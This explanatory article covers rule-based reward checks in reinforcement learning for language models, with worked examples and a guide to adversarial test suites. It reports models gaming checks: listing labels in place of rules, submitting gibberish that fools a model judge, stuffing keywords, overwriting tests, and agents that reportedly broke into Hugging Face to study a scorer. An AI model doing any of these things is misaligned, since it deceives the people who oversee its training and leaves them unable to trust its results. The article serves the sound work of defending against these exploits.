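# Testing rule-based reward functions before training: how deterministic checks are exploited and how to write adversarial test suites for them

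## Rule-based rewards and how training finds their gaps

In reinforcement learning, a model produces attempts, each attempt gets a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For language models, the score often comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict what people prefer. A rule-based reward function uses ordinary code instead. The code applies fixed rules to an output, or to the full record of what an agent did (a run), and returns a verdict. The trainer then computes the reward from that verdict. Researchers call this code a verifier or a check, and they call the training method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for turning a pre-trained language model into an assistant.

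### What a check does

Mathematics gives the simplest case. For grade-school word problems, the check in *Tulu 3* pulls the final number out of the model's answer and compares it with the reference answer. Tool calls need a little more. A tool call is a short piece of structured text with which a model asks other software to do something, such as booking a meeting. The check parses the text and compares the tool's name and each argument with the expected ones; Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, built checks of this kind for toy scheduling, email and search tools. For code, the trainer runs the model's program against test cases. For an agent, meaning a model that takes a series of actions in some software environment, the check can inspect what the actions left behind. If the task is to refund order 1182, a program opens the order database afterwards and looks at whether the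 status of order 1182 now reads "refunded". (An agent that refunded every order in the database would pass too, which is the kind of gap that matters here.)

A simple lookup can turn the verdict into a reward. *Tulu 3* gives 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and its training objective also penalizes the model for drifting away from its starting point. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model that made the approach popular, sums an accuracy verdict and a format verdict with equal weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that many systems use just 1 and 0. Some subtract penalties for particular faults.

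Rule-based rewards appealed partly because code seemed hard to fool. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) called rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". A month later, DeepSeek's researchers said they had kept neural reward models out of *DeepSeek-R1*'s reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without getting better at the real task. Rules do resist some manipulation, since confident prose can't change the result of comparing two numbers. But a program enforces only what its author wrote down, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checks that err and the consequences.

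### False acceptance and false rejection

A check makes a false acceptance when it passes a run that failed the task or broke the rule, and a false rejection when it rejects a run that completed the task and followed the rule.

False rejections often have mundane causes. For example, a string comparison rejects a model's answer of "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". One audit that Gupta and Joshi cite tested widely used mathematics checks on rewritten, mathematically equivalent versions of the reference answer. The checks accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on configuration.

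The logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) show how a false acceptance can happen. The model receives descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and must state a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The check tests whether the stated rule gives every listed train its correct label. A model can pass without finding a general rule by listing the labels themselves, as in "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound" and so on.

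Ray calculates the false-acceptance rate by dividing false acceptances by the number of truly wrong outputs, and the false-rejection rate by dividing false rejections by the number of truly correct ones. The false-rejection rate is therefore undefined for a test set that contains only wrong outputs.

"False positive" and "false negative" can mean opposite things in different fields. In RLVR papers the "positive" event is the reward, so Cai and colleagues, like nearly everyone in that literature, define a false positive as a wrong answer that the check accepted. People who write and test rules for intrusion detection or code linting use the same term for a needless alarm. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to email a customer without approval, and the check reports a violation even though the agent had approval. A rule tester would call this a false positive, while an RLVR researcher would call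 it a false negative. Someone who carries a target such as "under 1% false positives" from one field to the other will therefore control the wrong error. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" are clearer because they describe what happened to the run and mean the same thing in both fields.

### What one loophole earns

A loophole is a kind of wrong run that the check accepts and that the model can reach through actions it is allowed to take. Listing the trains is one example. We can see how training picks up a loophole by following the arithmetic of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training algorithm that DeepSeek-R1 popularised along with rule-based rewards.

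GRPO samples several attempts at the same task, and the check scores each of them. Every attempt then receives an advantage, which Gupta and Joshi write, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one task, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Two attempts solve the task, one passes through a loophole, and five fail. Three of the eight rewards are 1, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each failure gets about −0.77. The formula uses only the rewards, so the loophole attempt gets the same advantage as each of the two real solutions,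 which is one third of the group's total positive advantage.

On a harder task, where only the loophole passes, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation to about 0.331. The loophole's advantage doubles to about +2.65, because a rarer pass lies more standard deviations above the group mean. The seven failures each get about −0.38, though some may have been sensible partial work. Only the loophole has a positive advantage, so it is the only behaviour that training on this task reinforces.

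Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. The two advantages are then 0.625 and 0.875, so rarity raises a pass's advantage by less. The honest pass and the loophole pass still get equal advantages in the first group, and the loophole pass is still the only pass in the second.

Results from Helff and colleagues fit the harder case. The models they tested used the label-listing shortcut 40 times in the ten easiest levels of the benchmark and 458 times in the ten hardest. These counts come from finished models, not models in training, so they don't prove that the arithmetic above is the cause, but they do suggest that easy tasks alone are a weak test of a check.

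If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) report this problem in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, where a model of about 4 billion parameters had to explain why an access policy allows or blocks a request. When the check covered only the word "allow" or "block" and not the explanation, nearly every attempt passed at once, and 137 of 150 training steps provided no learning signal. The same thing happens once every attempt in a group uses a loophole, because no honest attempts remain to compete with it and the rewards no longer push the model back toward them.

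The worked example covers only one task. A real model uses the same parameters for all its tasks, so discouraging an answer on one task may also discourage it on others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) measured this effect in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a deliberately tiny network of about 100,000 parameters doing single-digit multiplication so that they could compute the probability of every possible answer at every step. Each of 64 problems accepted its correct answer and one wrong answer, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of the rewarded probability was on wrong answers. When no two problems shared a wrong answer, training cut that share to 2.5%, because it discouraged each wrong answer on all the problems that rejected it. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16%.

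That 16% has an error of ±5 percentage points, so the main experiment's result is hard to distinguish from no change. Growth was clear with a larger learning rate and with sampled GRPO. The equal reward in the example therefore doesn't mean that every loophole grows. At least in this toy setting, a wrong answer that works on only one task tends to disappear, and the main concern is a trick that works on almost every task.

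### Why reward is enough

A model can learn to exploit a gap in a check without reading the check's source code, spotting the bug or deciding to use it. The trainer samples attempts, the check scores them, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If a few attempts happen to exploit a gap, the update reinforces them along with everything else that passed.

Ray showed this without a language model. One of his search programs scored a pool of answer templates with a deliberately buggy mathematics check, kept those that scored well, changed them slightly and repeated the process. It never saw the check's code. By the final round its average reward was 0.967, but a stricter check found only 15.4% of its answers correct. Templates can't intend to cheat, so the result shows that a check can be exploited without intention. Both the checks and the templates were toys, so the numbers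 are little evidence of how quickly a real model would learn to do the same.

Real models behave similarly. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters on decimal arithmetic, using a check that was correct except for one planted flaw. It rewarded any output containing a chosen word, whatever the answer. When the word was "Certainly", outputs came to open with "Certainly!", followed by mostly correct reasoning. When it was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an output block containing an arbitrary number. It seems to have drifted toward the kind of text where the word appears, rather than just adding the word to its usual solution. The flaw was learnable because it was consistent, whereas random errors give training no pattern to reinforce.

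Training can exploit a gap only if the model sometimes produces the wrong output, because an output that is never sampled earns no reward and cannot be reinforced. Arunkumar and colleagues make this central to their account. One of their checks tested whether the reasons a model cited were enough to determine the decision, but it did not penalize extra, irrelevant reasons, which are easy for a language model to add. One explanation from late in training cited eight features of a request when three were enough to determine the decision. On held-out cases, the check's score ended at 0.940, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The harm was in the same direction in every replication, but its size varied a lot.

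The problem also doesn't show up in the reward curve. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, point out that RLVR maximises the total share of accepted attempts, including those accepted in error. Suppose the check accepts 50% of attempts and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all attempts are correct. Later it accepts 80%, and half of those are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, but the share of correct attempts has fallen from 45% to 40%.

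They also prove a stronger claim about the complete training record, which includes every prompt, output, verdict and gradient. If the verdicts are the only information about correctness in the record, then it has the same distribution whether all the accepted outputs are correct or some are wrong. No monitor using only that record can distinguish the two cases. This follows almost immediately, because the true labels never entered the process and so can't have affected the record. Someone has to bring in outside judgement, either by examining accepted outputs during training or by attacking the check before training starts.

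### Loopholes and tampering

"Reward hacking" covers two different things. In a loophole, the grader runs exactly as written and the output satisfies it. In reward tampering, the agent alters or attacks the grader. Helff and colleagues list examples of tampering from earlier work on coding agents: overwriting the unit tests, patching the scoring function while the program runs, and deleting assertions. Gupta and Joshi also treat access that lets a model change its verifier and mistakes in the check itself as separate points where errors enter training.

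One way to classify an exploit is to imagine the check running on a machine that the agent cannot alter. A loophole would still earn reward there, but overwriting the tests would not. Some cases are still hard to classify. During training runs for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into the content it was supposed to write, which overwhelmed the language model that judged part of the result. This counts as a loophole because the agent used only a permitted action, even though it worked by disabling a judge. The exploit also depended on the judge being a language model, and a fixed rule would have failed in some other way.

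Tampering is a real risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main motive seems to have been to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR. Isolation and tight permissions defend against tampering, but not against loopholes in the rule itself. An engineer can find those by testing the rule before any model trains on it.

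## Stating a constraint before coding its check

Suppose a shop gives its customer-service agent this rule: "before returning more than $100 in total on an order, the agent must have the customer's confirmation of that amount." Most people would understand the rule, but a programmer writing a check for it would need more detail. Does "sure, whatever" in the chat count as confirmation? Do two refunds of $60 need confirmation? If the payment tool reports an error and the agent tries again, has it returned the money once or twice? A programmer who starts coding without answers will settle these questions by accident, and training will then reward whatever the code accepts.

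It is safer to settle the details of a constraint in writing before coding its check. The written rule should state when it applies, what must be true in those cases, which records show this, any exceptions, and the exact boundary values.

### Guard and assertion

In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) rewrote instruction documents for agents as rules that each state a condition and how the agent shall behave when it holds. For example, "Always use Excel formulas instead of calculating values in Python" became a rule that applies when the agent adds calculated values to a spreadsheet. They dropped sentences that no run could break, such as the author's name or the reason for writing the document, and split any sentence that made two demands. A language model proposed the rules, and people corrected them against the source text.

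*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division in code. Its system, AgentRx, looks for the step where a failed agent run went wrong. Each constraint has a guard, which tests whether the constraint applies at a given step, and an assertion, which tests whether the agent kept it. If the guard is false, AgentRx records "skip" and does not evaluate the assertion. In the refund rule, the guard is true when a refund takes the order's total above $100, and the assertion is true if the customer had already confirmed the amount.

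If a guard is too narrow, the check misses real violations. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports this failure in one of its own checks, which was meant to catch invented legal citations. The check built its search pattern from a list of known law reporters (the series that publish court decisions), then looked up each match in the same list. The invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100" passed because the pattern didn't match it, so it was never looked up.

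A run can satisfy an assertion and still defeat the rule's purpose. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) applied twenty rules to 456 recorded runs of a telecom support agent. One rule required the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling a top-up, and all 181 runs to which it applied passed. In one of them, the agent read twice that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB, told the customer there was plenty left, and then charged $2 for another gigabyte. A better assertion would require a reading that showed the allowance had run out. Huang tested for this separately, and five runs failed. Before coding an assertion, it helps to look for a run that would satisfy it but defeat its purpose.

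Separating the guard from the assertion also lets a check count how often a rule applied. Another of Huang's rules forbade the agent to restore a phone line after a record had shown that its contract had ended. The rule applied in only 32 of 456 runs, and the agent broke it in 30 of them. Counting all 456 runs would give a pass rate of 93%, even though the agent kept the rule in only two of the runs where it applied. (The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.) A low count can also mean that nobody has tested a rule. Tan and colleagues found that, across five combinations of agent and model, benchmark runs exercised only 39% to 46% of the rules on average.

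### Four verdicts

A check therefore needs more than "pass" and "fail".

| Verdict | Meaning | Example for the refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The rule applied and the agent kept it | The customer confirmed $120 before a $120 refund |
| Violated | The rule applied and the agent broke it | The agent refunded $120 without confirmation |
| Not applicable | The guard was never true | The only refund was for $40 |
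| Unknown | The check could not read the evidence it needed | The payment ledger was unreachable |

A run can contain several refunds, so the author also has to state how their verdicts combine. Any violation should make the whole run a violation. If there are no violations, any unknown should make the run unknown. The run satisfies the rule only if the rule applied at least once and there were no violations or unknowns.

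Existing systems often have only three verdicts. AgentRx's formal definition uses satisfied, violated and skip, while Bhardwaj and colleagues use pass, reject and "incapacity", their term for when a check can't determine which of the two applies. All four verdicts have a precedent in OASIS's *xacml v4.0 csd01*, a draft standard for access control policies, which allows the decisions Permit, Deny, Indeterminate and NotApplicable.

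Scoring "not applicable" as a pass rewards agents for avoiding situations where the constraint applies. Logicians call such a pass vacuous. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking chip designs, gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is true of a system that never receives a request. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an earlier estimate that about 20% of specifications pass vacuously when engineers first verify a new hardware design, and that these passes always indicate a real problem.

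Agent benchmarks have the problem too. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) cites a finding that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because its check accepted empty responses. An agent that never issues a refund would likewise get a perfect score on the refund rule, and a reward that penalises wrong actions but not lack of progress has the same weakness. *SkillAxe* (2026), a system for improving agents' instructions, avoids these unearned passes by marking a rule as irrelevant when its subject is absent and leaving it out of the score.

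Scoring "unknown" as a pass is just as risky. AgentRx generated a check similar to the refund rule. It requires an agent to describe a change to an order and get the user's agreement before making it. A language model judges each requirement as clearly met, clearly broken or unclear. The check discards the unclear ones, so it returns "pass" when every requirement is unclear. This makes sense for diagnosing failures, where a false alarm can send an investigator to the wrong step. Used as a reward, however, the check would give credit to runs in which nobody could find the user's confirmation.

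Scoring every unknown as a violation would also be wrong, because it would penalize the agent for a broken server. Bhardwaj and colleagues decide by who owns the file, which the author declares before the run. If the agent had to produce the file and it is missing or malformed, the check should reject the work. If the unreadable file is the check's own reference data, which the agent may not touch, the check should report the result as unknown.

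Before this policy, 24 checks reported an agent's empty or broken file as an inability to judge. In tests on deliberately damaged outputs, 84 of 233 cases came back as "not judged" and were left out of the error rate, which then looked perfect. An error rate should therefore be reported with the number of unjudged cases. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) similarly counts passes whose effects nobody read back as a separate class.

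### What must change and what must stay the same

Many constraints concern the state of a system after an agent finishes its task. A postcondition specifies what must have changed, and a frame condition specifies what must have stayed the same.

In one of the τ-bench runs that Barke and colleagues studied, an agent trying to cancel a garden hose from a pending order cancelled the entire order. A check with only the postcondition "the hose is cancelled" would pass this run, so it also needs the frame condition "every other item is still on order", which the run violates. The shop's policy didn't allow partial cancellations, so anyone who wrote down both conditions would also have had to decide what a correct run should do instead.

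A program can test a frame condition by comparing snapshots of the database from before and after the run. The check's author has to list the permitted changes. For a refund on order 1182, these might be the order's status, one new row in the payment ledger and some timestamps. Any other difference is a violation. If the list omits the timestamps, the check will reject every legitimate run.

When a check lacks a frame condition, deleting data can be the easiest way to pass. In a task from Bhardwaj and colleagues, an agent repaired a set of accounts, and the check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both requirements, so an agent could have passed by deleting everything. The prompt forbade deleting rows, but no code enforced this. The repaired check requires every original transaction ID to be present at the end. This is stronger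 than requiring a non-empty ledger because it also catches an agent that deletes only the troublesome rows.

### Choosing the evidence

A check can read text the model wrote, such as its closing message, or records the environment wrote, such as a payment ledger. The model can write "the refund is complete" without issuing a refund, so its own text is weak evidence.

Huang's telecom runs suggest that an agent's claim to have fixed a fault is weak evidence that it did. Agents made this claim 181 times, and in 123 of those cases the agent had no healthy diagnostic result from after its last change. Some of those repairs may have worked anyway, but the claims don't show which ones. Tan and colleagues accept a final message as evidence of compliance only when the rule is about the message itself.

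Even when a check tests a message, the standard should come from outside the model. In one run, an agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx's check counted the available options in the shop software's response and compared that count with the agent's number.

Who chose a value matters more than where it is stored. Suppose the agent fills in the refund tool's "customer_confirmed" field. The payment system will store the value in its ledger, but it's still only the agent's claim. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check self-attested if the party being judged controls the value the check reads.

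Environment records also have limits. A log of tool calls shows what the agent attempted, which may differ from what the system executed, and a customer record may be out of date. Huang therefore distinguishes "never restore a line after a record has shown an ended contract" from "never restore a line whose contract has ended". A program can check the first rule from the run, but it can check the second only if the records are accurate and the run includes them.

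Huang also proves that if two runs leave identical evidence and only one breaks the rule, no check that reads only that evidence can judge both correctly. Whoever writes the check has to either make the environment record more or narrow the rule.

Four of Huang's twenty rules used information about the underlying fault that the agent never had. Such rules can be reasonable in an audit, but in training they could penalise a choice that was sensible given what the agent knew.

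### When code should not decide

Some constraints, such as "Explain the refund politely", shouldn't get a deterministic check because meeting them depends on meaning. A program that searched for "please" and "sorry" would mostly train the model to write those words.

Even simple facts are hard to extract from prose. AgentRx's T-shirt check looks for a number directly before the word "available" and, if it finds none, takes the first number in the message. Given the truthful reply "For order 1182, 10 T-shirt options are available", it would compare 1182 with the correct count, 10, and report a violation.

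Bhardwaj and colleagues say requirements that seem to need judgement can usually be restated as deterministic tests, although their evidence is their own catalogue of checks. If a requirement can't be restated this way, a language model can judge the run, with some error. Tan and colleagues' judge, choosing between "not covered", "pass" and "fail", agreed with human labels in about 82% of sampled cases.

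An author who combines a model judge with a deterministic check should require both to pass. Adding the judge can then increase false rejections but not false acceptances, because the combination still rejects everything the deterministic check would reject alone.

If neither code nor a judge has access to the evidence needed to check a constraint, listing it as unchecked is the honest option. Huang's methods left 49 of the 456 runs unflagged, and Huang explicitly declines to treat those runs as compliant.

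### The refund rule in full

The difficult phrase in the refund rule is "the customer's confirmation". A "yes" in the chat might refer to the amount, the order or something else, and a program can't reliably determine which. Changing the environment is easier than interpreting the chat. Suppose the agent can open a form that shows the customer the order number and the new refund total. The customer, who may be simulated during training, accepts or declines, and the shop's server records the reply. The agent can't answer the form itself, and only an accepted form counts as confirmation.

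This is stricter than the original sentence, so the agent's instructions have to mention the form. Otherwise the check would reject agents that followed their instructions and got a clear "yes" in the chat. Rana and Ivanov use the term "artifact drift" for cases in which separately written instructions and checks come to describe different tasks. They generate both from one specification. For a single rule, a shared written statement can do much of the same work:

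| Part | Decision |
|---|---|
| Guard | The agent issues a refund that appears in the payment ledger and brings the order's total above $100.00 |
| Assertion | The customer's latest form reply for that order, before the refund, accepted a total at least as high as the new one |
| Evidence | The payment ledger and the server's record of form replies |
| Exceptions | None |
| Boundary | A total of exactly $100.00 needs no confirmation; $100.01 does |

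The total includes every earlier refund on the order, even one from a previous conversation. If the agent refunds $60 twice, the rule doesn't apply to the first refund. The second brings the total to $120, so the customer must already have accepted a form showing at least $120, not just the second $60.

"At least as high" allows the customer to accept $150 once and receive it as $110 and then $40. It also allows an agent to stop after $110, but a postcondition on the final total would catch that failure to finish the task.

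For retries, the check counts ledger entries and ignores the number of tool calls. Suppose the customer accepts $120, the refund tool times out and the agent tries again. If the first attempt failed, the ledger contains one refund of $120, which the earlier confirmation still covers, so the run satisfies the rule. If the first attempt succeeded and only the reply was lost, the second refund brings the total to $240, which the customer never accepted, so the run violates the rule. For this to be fair, the environment must let the agent look at the ledger before retrying.

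An unconfirmed refund that the payment system refuses doesn't trigger the guard, because it leaves no ledger entry. A shop that wants to forbid the attempt needs a separate rule about proposed calls. Two $90 refunds on separate orders don't trigger the guard either, because the limit applies per order. If the shop later exempts recalled products, the exemption belongs in the guard and should depend on a recall flag that the agent can't set.

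## Loopholes in checks on answers, formats and code

A check can be faulty even when the rule it implements is carefully stated. The simplest checks examine one output, such as the answer to a maths problem, a tool call or a piece of code. They have to find the answer in the model's text, parse it, compare it with a reference, select which requirements to test and, if the output is code, run it. Ray deliberately introduced short, ordinary mistakes at these stages, and the resulting checks accepted most of the wrong outputs he generated.

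### Finding and parsing the answer

One of Ray's mistakes is to take the first number in a response as the answer. Suppose the question is 6 × 7 and the model writes "42 looks tempting, but the final answer is 48." The check takes 42 as the answer and gives the reward. Taking the last number instead can also be exploited, because "The final answer is 48, not 42" would pass. Accepting any response that contains the right number is worse, because a model could write out every whole number from 1 to 100 and pass any problem whose answer lies in that range.

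A common fix is to require a marker, such as "Final answer:", and read only what follows it. A model can then write "Final answer: 42" on one line and "Final answer: 48" on the next. If the check passes the output when either line is right, the model can raise its chance of reward by giving several answers, so Ray's stricter check rejects any output whose marked answers disagree. Requiring the marker also makes the check reject correct answers without it.

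Whether a check should accept an answer that isn't marked as final depends on what the task asked for. Ray also tested Math-Verify, an open-source maths check from Hugging Face, and it accepted every output that mentioned the right value in prose without stating a final answer. He describes this as a mismatch between two definitions of an acceptable answer. The mismatch may be harmless in an evaluation, but anyone who uses the library as a reward should know about it.

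A check and a tool can parse the same tool call differently. Models usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields, or keys, with values. Suppose a model writes an email call with the same key twice: {"to": "ana@shop.example", "to": "bob@shop.example"}. Many parsers silently keep one of the two values. If the check's parser keeps Ana's address and the email tool's parser keeps Bob's, the check approves an email to Ana but the tool sends it to Bob. Ray's strict check prevents this by rejecting duplicate keys.

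Another buggy check extracts anything in the response that looks like a JSON object. It would pass "I won't book this meeting, but the call would have been {…}", which is a refusal with a correct call inside. The safest check parses the whole output exactly as the tool will and rejects whatever the tool would reject.

### Comparing values

Checks on numerical answers often allow a small error, but one tolerance rarely suits a whole dataset. If a check accepts anything within 0.01 of the reference, "0" passes when the correct probability is 0.004. It also passes for every other quantity below 0.01, so a model could learn to answer "0" whenever it expects a small number. A relative tolerance of 1% avoids this, but it accepts 1930 as the year the Second World War ended.

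On ordinary outputs, though, rule-based maths checks mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 problems from each of four maths training sets, collected two model answers to each, and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the reference. GPT-4o agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 labels. They later added a general-science dataset. The table gives the share of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's correct answers that each of three popular checks accepted.

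| Check | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The Verl check mainly compares strings. The other two can interpret mathematical notation, but they still reject many answers equivalent to the reference. On an angle problem, a check rejected "45°" because the reference answer was π/4. On a problem asking for the number of points where a polygon's diagonals cross, a check rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 because the reference answer was written as "n choose 4" in binomial notation.

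False rejections become more common as models improve. Math-Verify accepted only 92% of the correct answers from two reasoning models, well below its rate for weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve complex problems that weaker ones can't, and the checks misjudge the answers to those problems more often. Weaker models get the same problems wrong, so the check correctly rejects their answers and the results don't reveal the fault. A false-rejection rate measured before training may therefore understate the rate at the end of training.

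At least 98% of the answers that each check accepted were correct. These answers were attempts to solve the problems, written by models that had not been trained against the checks. Math-Verify scored well here but still accepted Ray's unmarked answers. A check's accuracy on ordinary outputs is weak evidence of how it will handle outputs that training has selected for passing.

### Adding a language model as a second judge

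Huang and colleagues tried to recover the rejected answers with a hybrid check, in which a small language model rechecks everything the rules reject. An answer passes if either the rules or the model accepts it. Unlike requiring both to accept, this can add false acceptances but not false rejections.

With an off-the-shelf judge of 1.5 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the hybrid check averaged 57.3 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0 when trained with the rules alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge. Among the correct answers that the rules had rejected, the share it recognised rose from 49% to 62%, and a larger share of its acceptances were right.

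Training with the better judge gave worse results. After about 450 steps the reward jumped, while GPT-4o's grades for the same outputs fell. The model had learned to submit a single symbol, such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish, and the judge accepted them. Its best checkpoint averaged 55.6, barely above the average from training with the rules alone. The damage was clearer on general science, where the model's best score on a set of graduate-level questions was 35.9, slightly below its score of 36.4 before training. Training with the rules alone had raised that score to 41.4.

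The team then wrote 13 kinds of fake answer and tested them on a range of judges, using 471 problems. The fake answers included empty symbols, gibberish, instructions aimed at the judge, and opening claims such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct". One 1.5-billion-parameter maths model accepted a lone symbol or similar answer 44% of the time, and a fake answer based on explanatory text 78% of the time. Larger judges generally did better, but a 72-billion-parameter maths model still accepted the explanatory fake answer 38% of the time.

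Fine-tuning had made the team's own judge easier to fool with opening claims (35% instead of 22%) but had cut its acceptance of gibberish from 21% to 11%. Gibberish was still one of the two exploits that appeared in training, so an exploit doesn't need to work often for a model to find it. The off-the-shelf judge accepted empty symbols 24% of the time in these probes, but the model in training never exploited this. The researchers suspect that their model was too weak to find the exploit, so one clean training run is limited evidence that a judge is safe.

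The most robust judges were two versions of xVerify, which output a verdict without reasoning in text first. Each accepted at most 1.1% of the fakes in the six main patterns. When the team trained a model against one of them, in a single run, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades. All these judges are from model generations of 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

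### Requirements the check never tests

A check can parse an answer correctly and still test too little of it. One of Ray's buggy tool-call checks only confirms that the required keys are present. If a user asks for a meeting with Ana on Tuesday at ten, the call {"person": "", "day": "banana", "time": ""} passes. Checking the values fixes this. The check should also test for unexpected keys, since an extra "invite_everyone" field could change what the tool does.

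The same gap appears in code when the check runs only the tests that the model can see. Suppose the prompt asks for a factorial function and shows two tests, one checking that an input of 3 returns 6 and the other that 5 returns 120. A program that returns 6 for 3, 120 for 5 and nothing for any other number passes both, but it would fail hidden tests on other inputs.

Helff and colleagues found this behaviour in commercial models, which sometimes passed the train puzzles by listing the trains' labels instead of stating a rule. In one puzzle, GPT-5 mini listed the labels openly. GPT-5 wrote another list as a rule, saying that a train is eastbound if it contains one particular car, or another particular car, and so on through the set. Helff and colleagues suggest that such answers may reflect pressure to hide the exploit. The evidence for this is thin, because the prompt asked for a rule and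 the model may simply have followed that instruction.

Isomorphic perturbation testing was invented to separate real rules from lists of labelled trains. The test runs the model's answer on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name but the same colour, length and other features. The rule "A train is eastbound if it carries a red car" still labels every train correctly, but "Train 0 is eastbound" fails because the copy has no train 0. An answer that passes on the original and fails on the copy counts as a shortcut. The method needs only the model's output, so it works on models whose weights and reasoning are private.

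Each model attempted 250 puzzles at each of four difficulty levels. The middle columns show the number of shortcuts it took, and the last column shows the share of hard puzzles where its answer passed on the renamed copy.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
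| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Eight other models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three from the Ministral family, took no shortcuts at all. (The paper's text gives totals that differ from its table by one here and there.)

The original check would have counted shortcuts as passes, giving GPT-5 nano a score of about 77% on the hard puzzles and GPT-5 about 50%, so the weakest GPT-5 model would have looked like the best. GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts as its reasoning effort increased, from none at low effort to 83 at high effort.

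Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because every model that took them appears to have been trained with it, although people outside OpenAI can't confirm this for its models. But the two OLMo-3 models were also trained with RLVR and took no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, changing only the check used as the reward. With the original check, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together for about 250 steps, then diverged, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one model size and one kind of puzzle, but it shows that the check alone can produce the behaviour.

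Renaming catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could instead list the full description of each eastbound train ("it has a red car and two short blue ones, or it has…"), and that list would still pass on the renamed copy. Testing the rule on new trains would catch many such answers.

### Format constraints

Many training sets now include requests with constraints that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count or a list of required keywords. The check tests only the constraints, so a response can pass without answering the request. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of such constraints called IFBench, describes a prompt that asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The prompt also required at least 972 words, five uses of the word "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted passages.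 The trained model repeatedly wrote the keywords in bold and never mentioned flowers or prices.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on such constraints raised its IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its maths score barely changed.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, repeated the experiment with five model set-ups of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the share of IFBench prompts whose constraints the model met rose from 27% to 45%, but a language model judge's rating of how well the responses answered the requests fell from 4.5 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 10. In all three pairs of public OLMo 3 checkpoints they compared, the version after RLVR also met more constraints and answered the requests less well.

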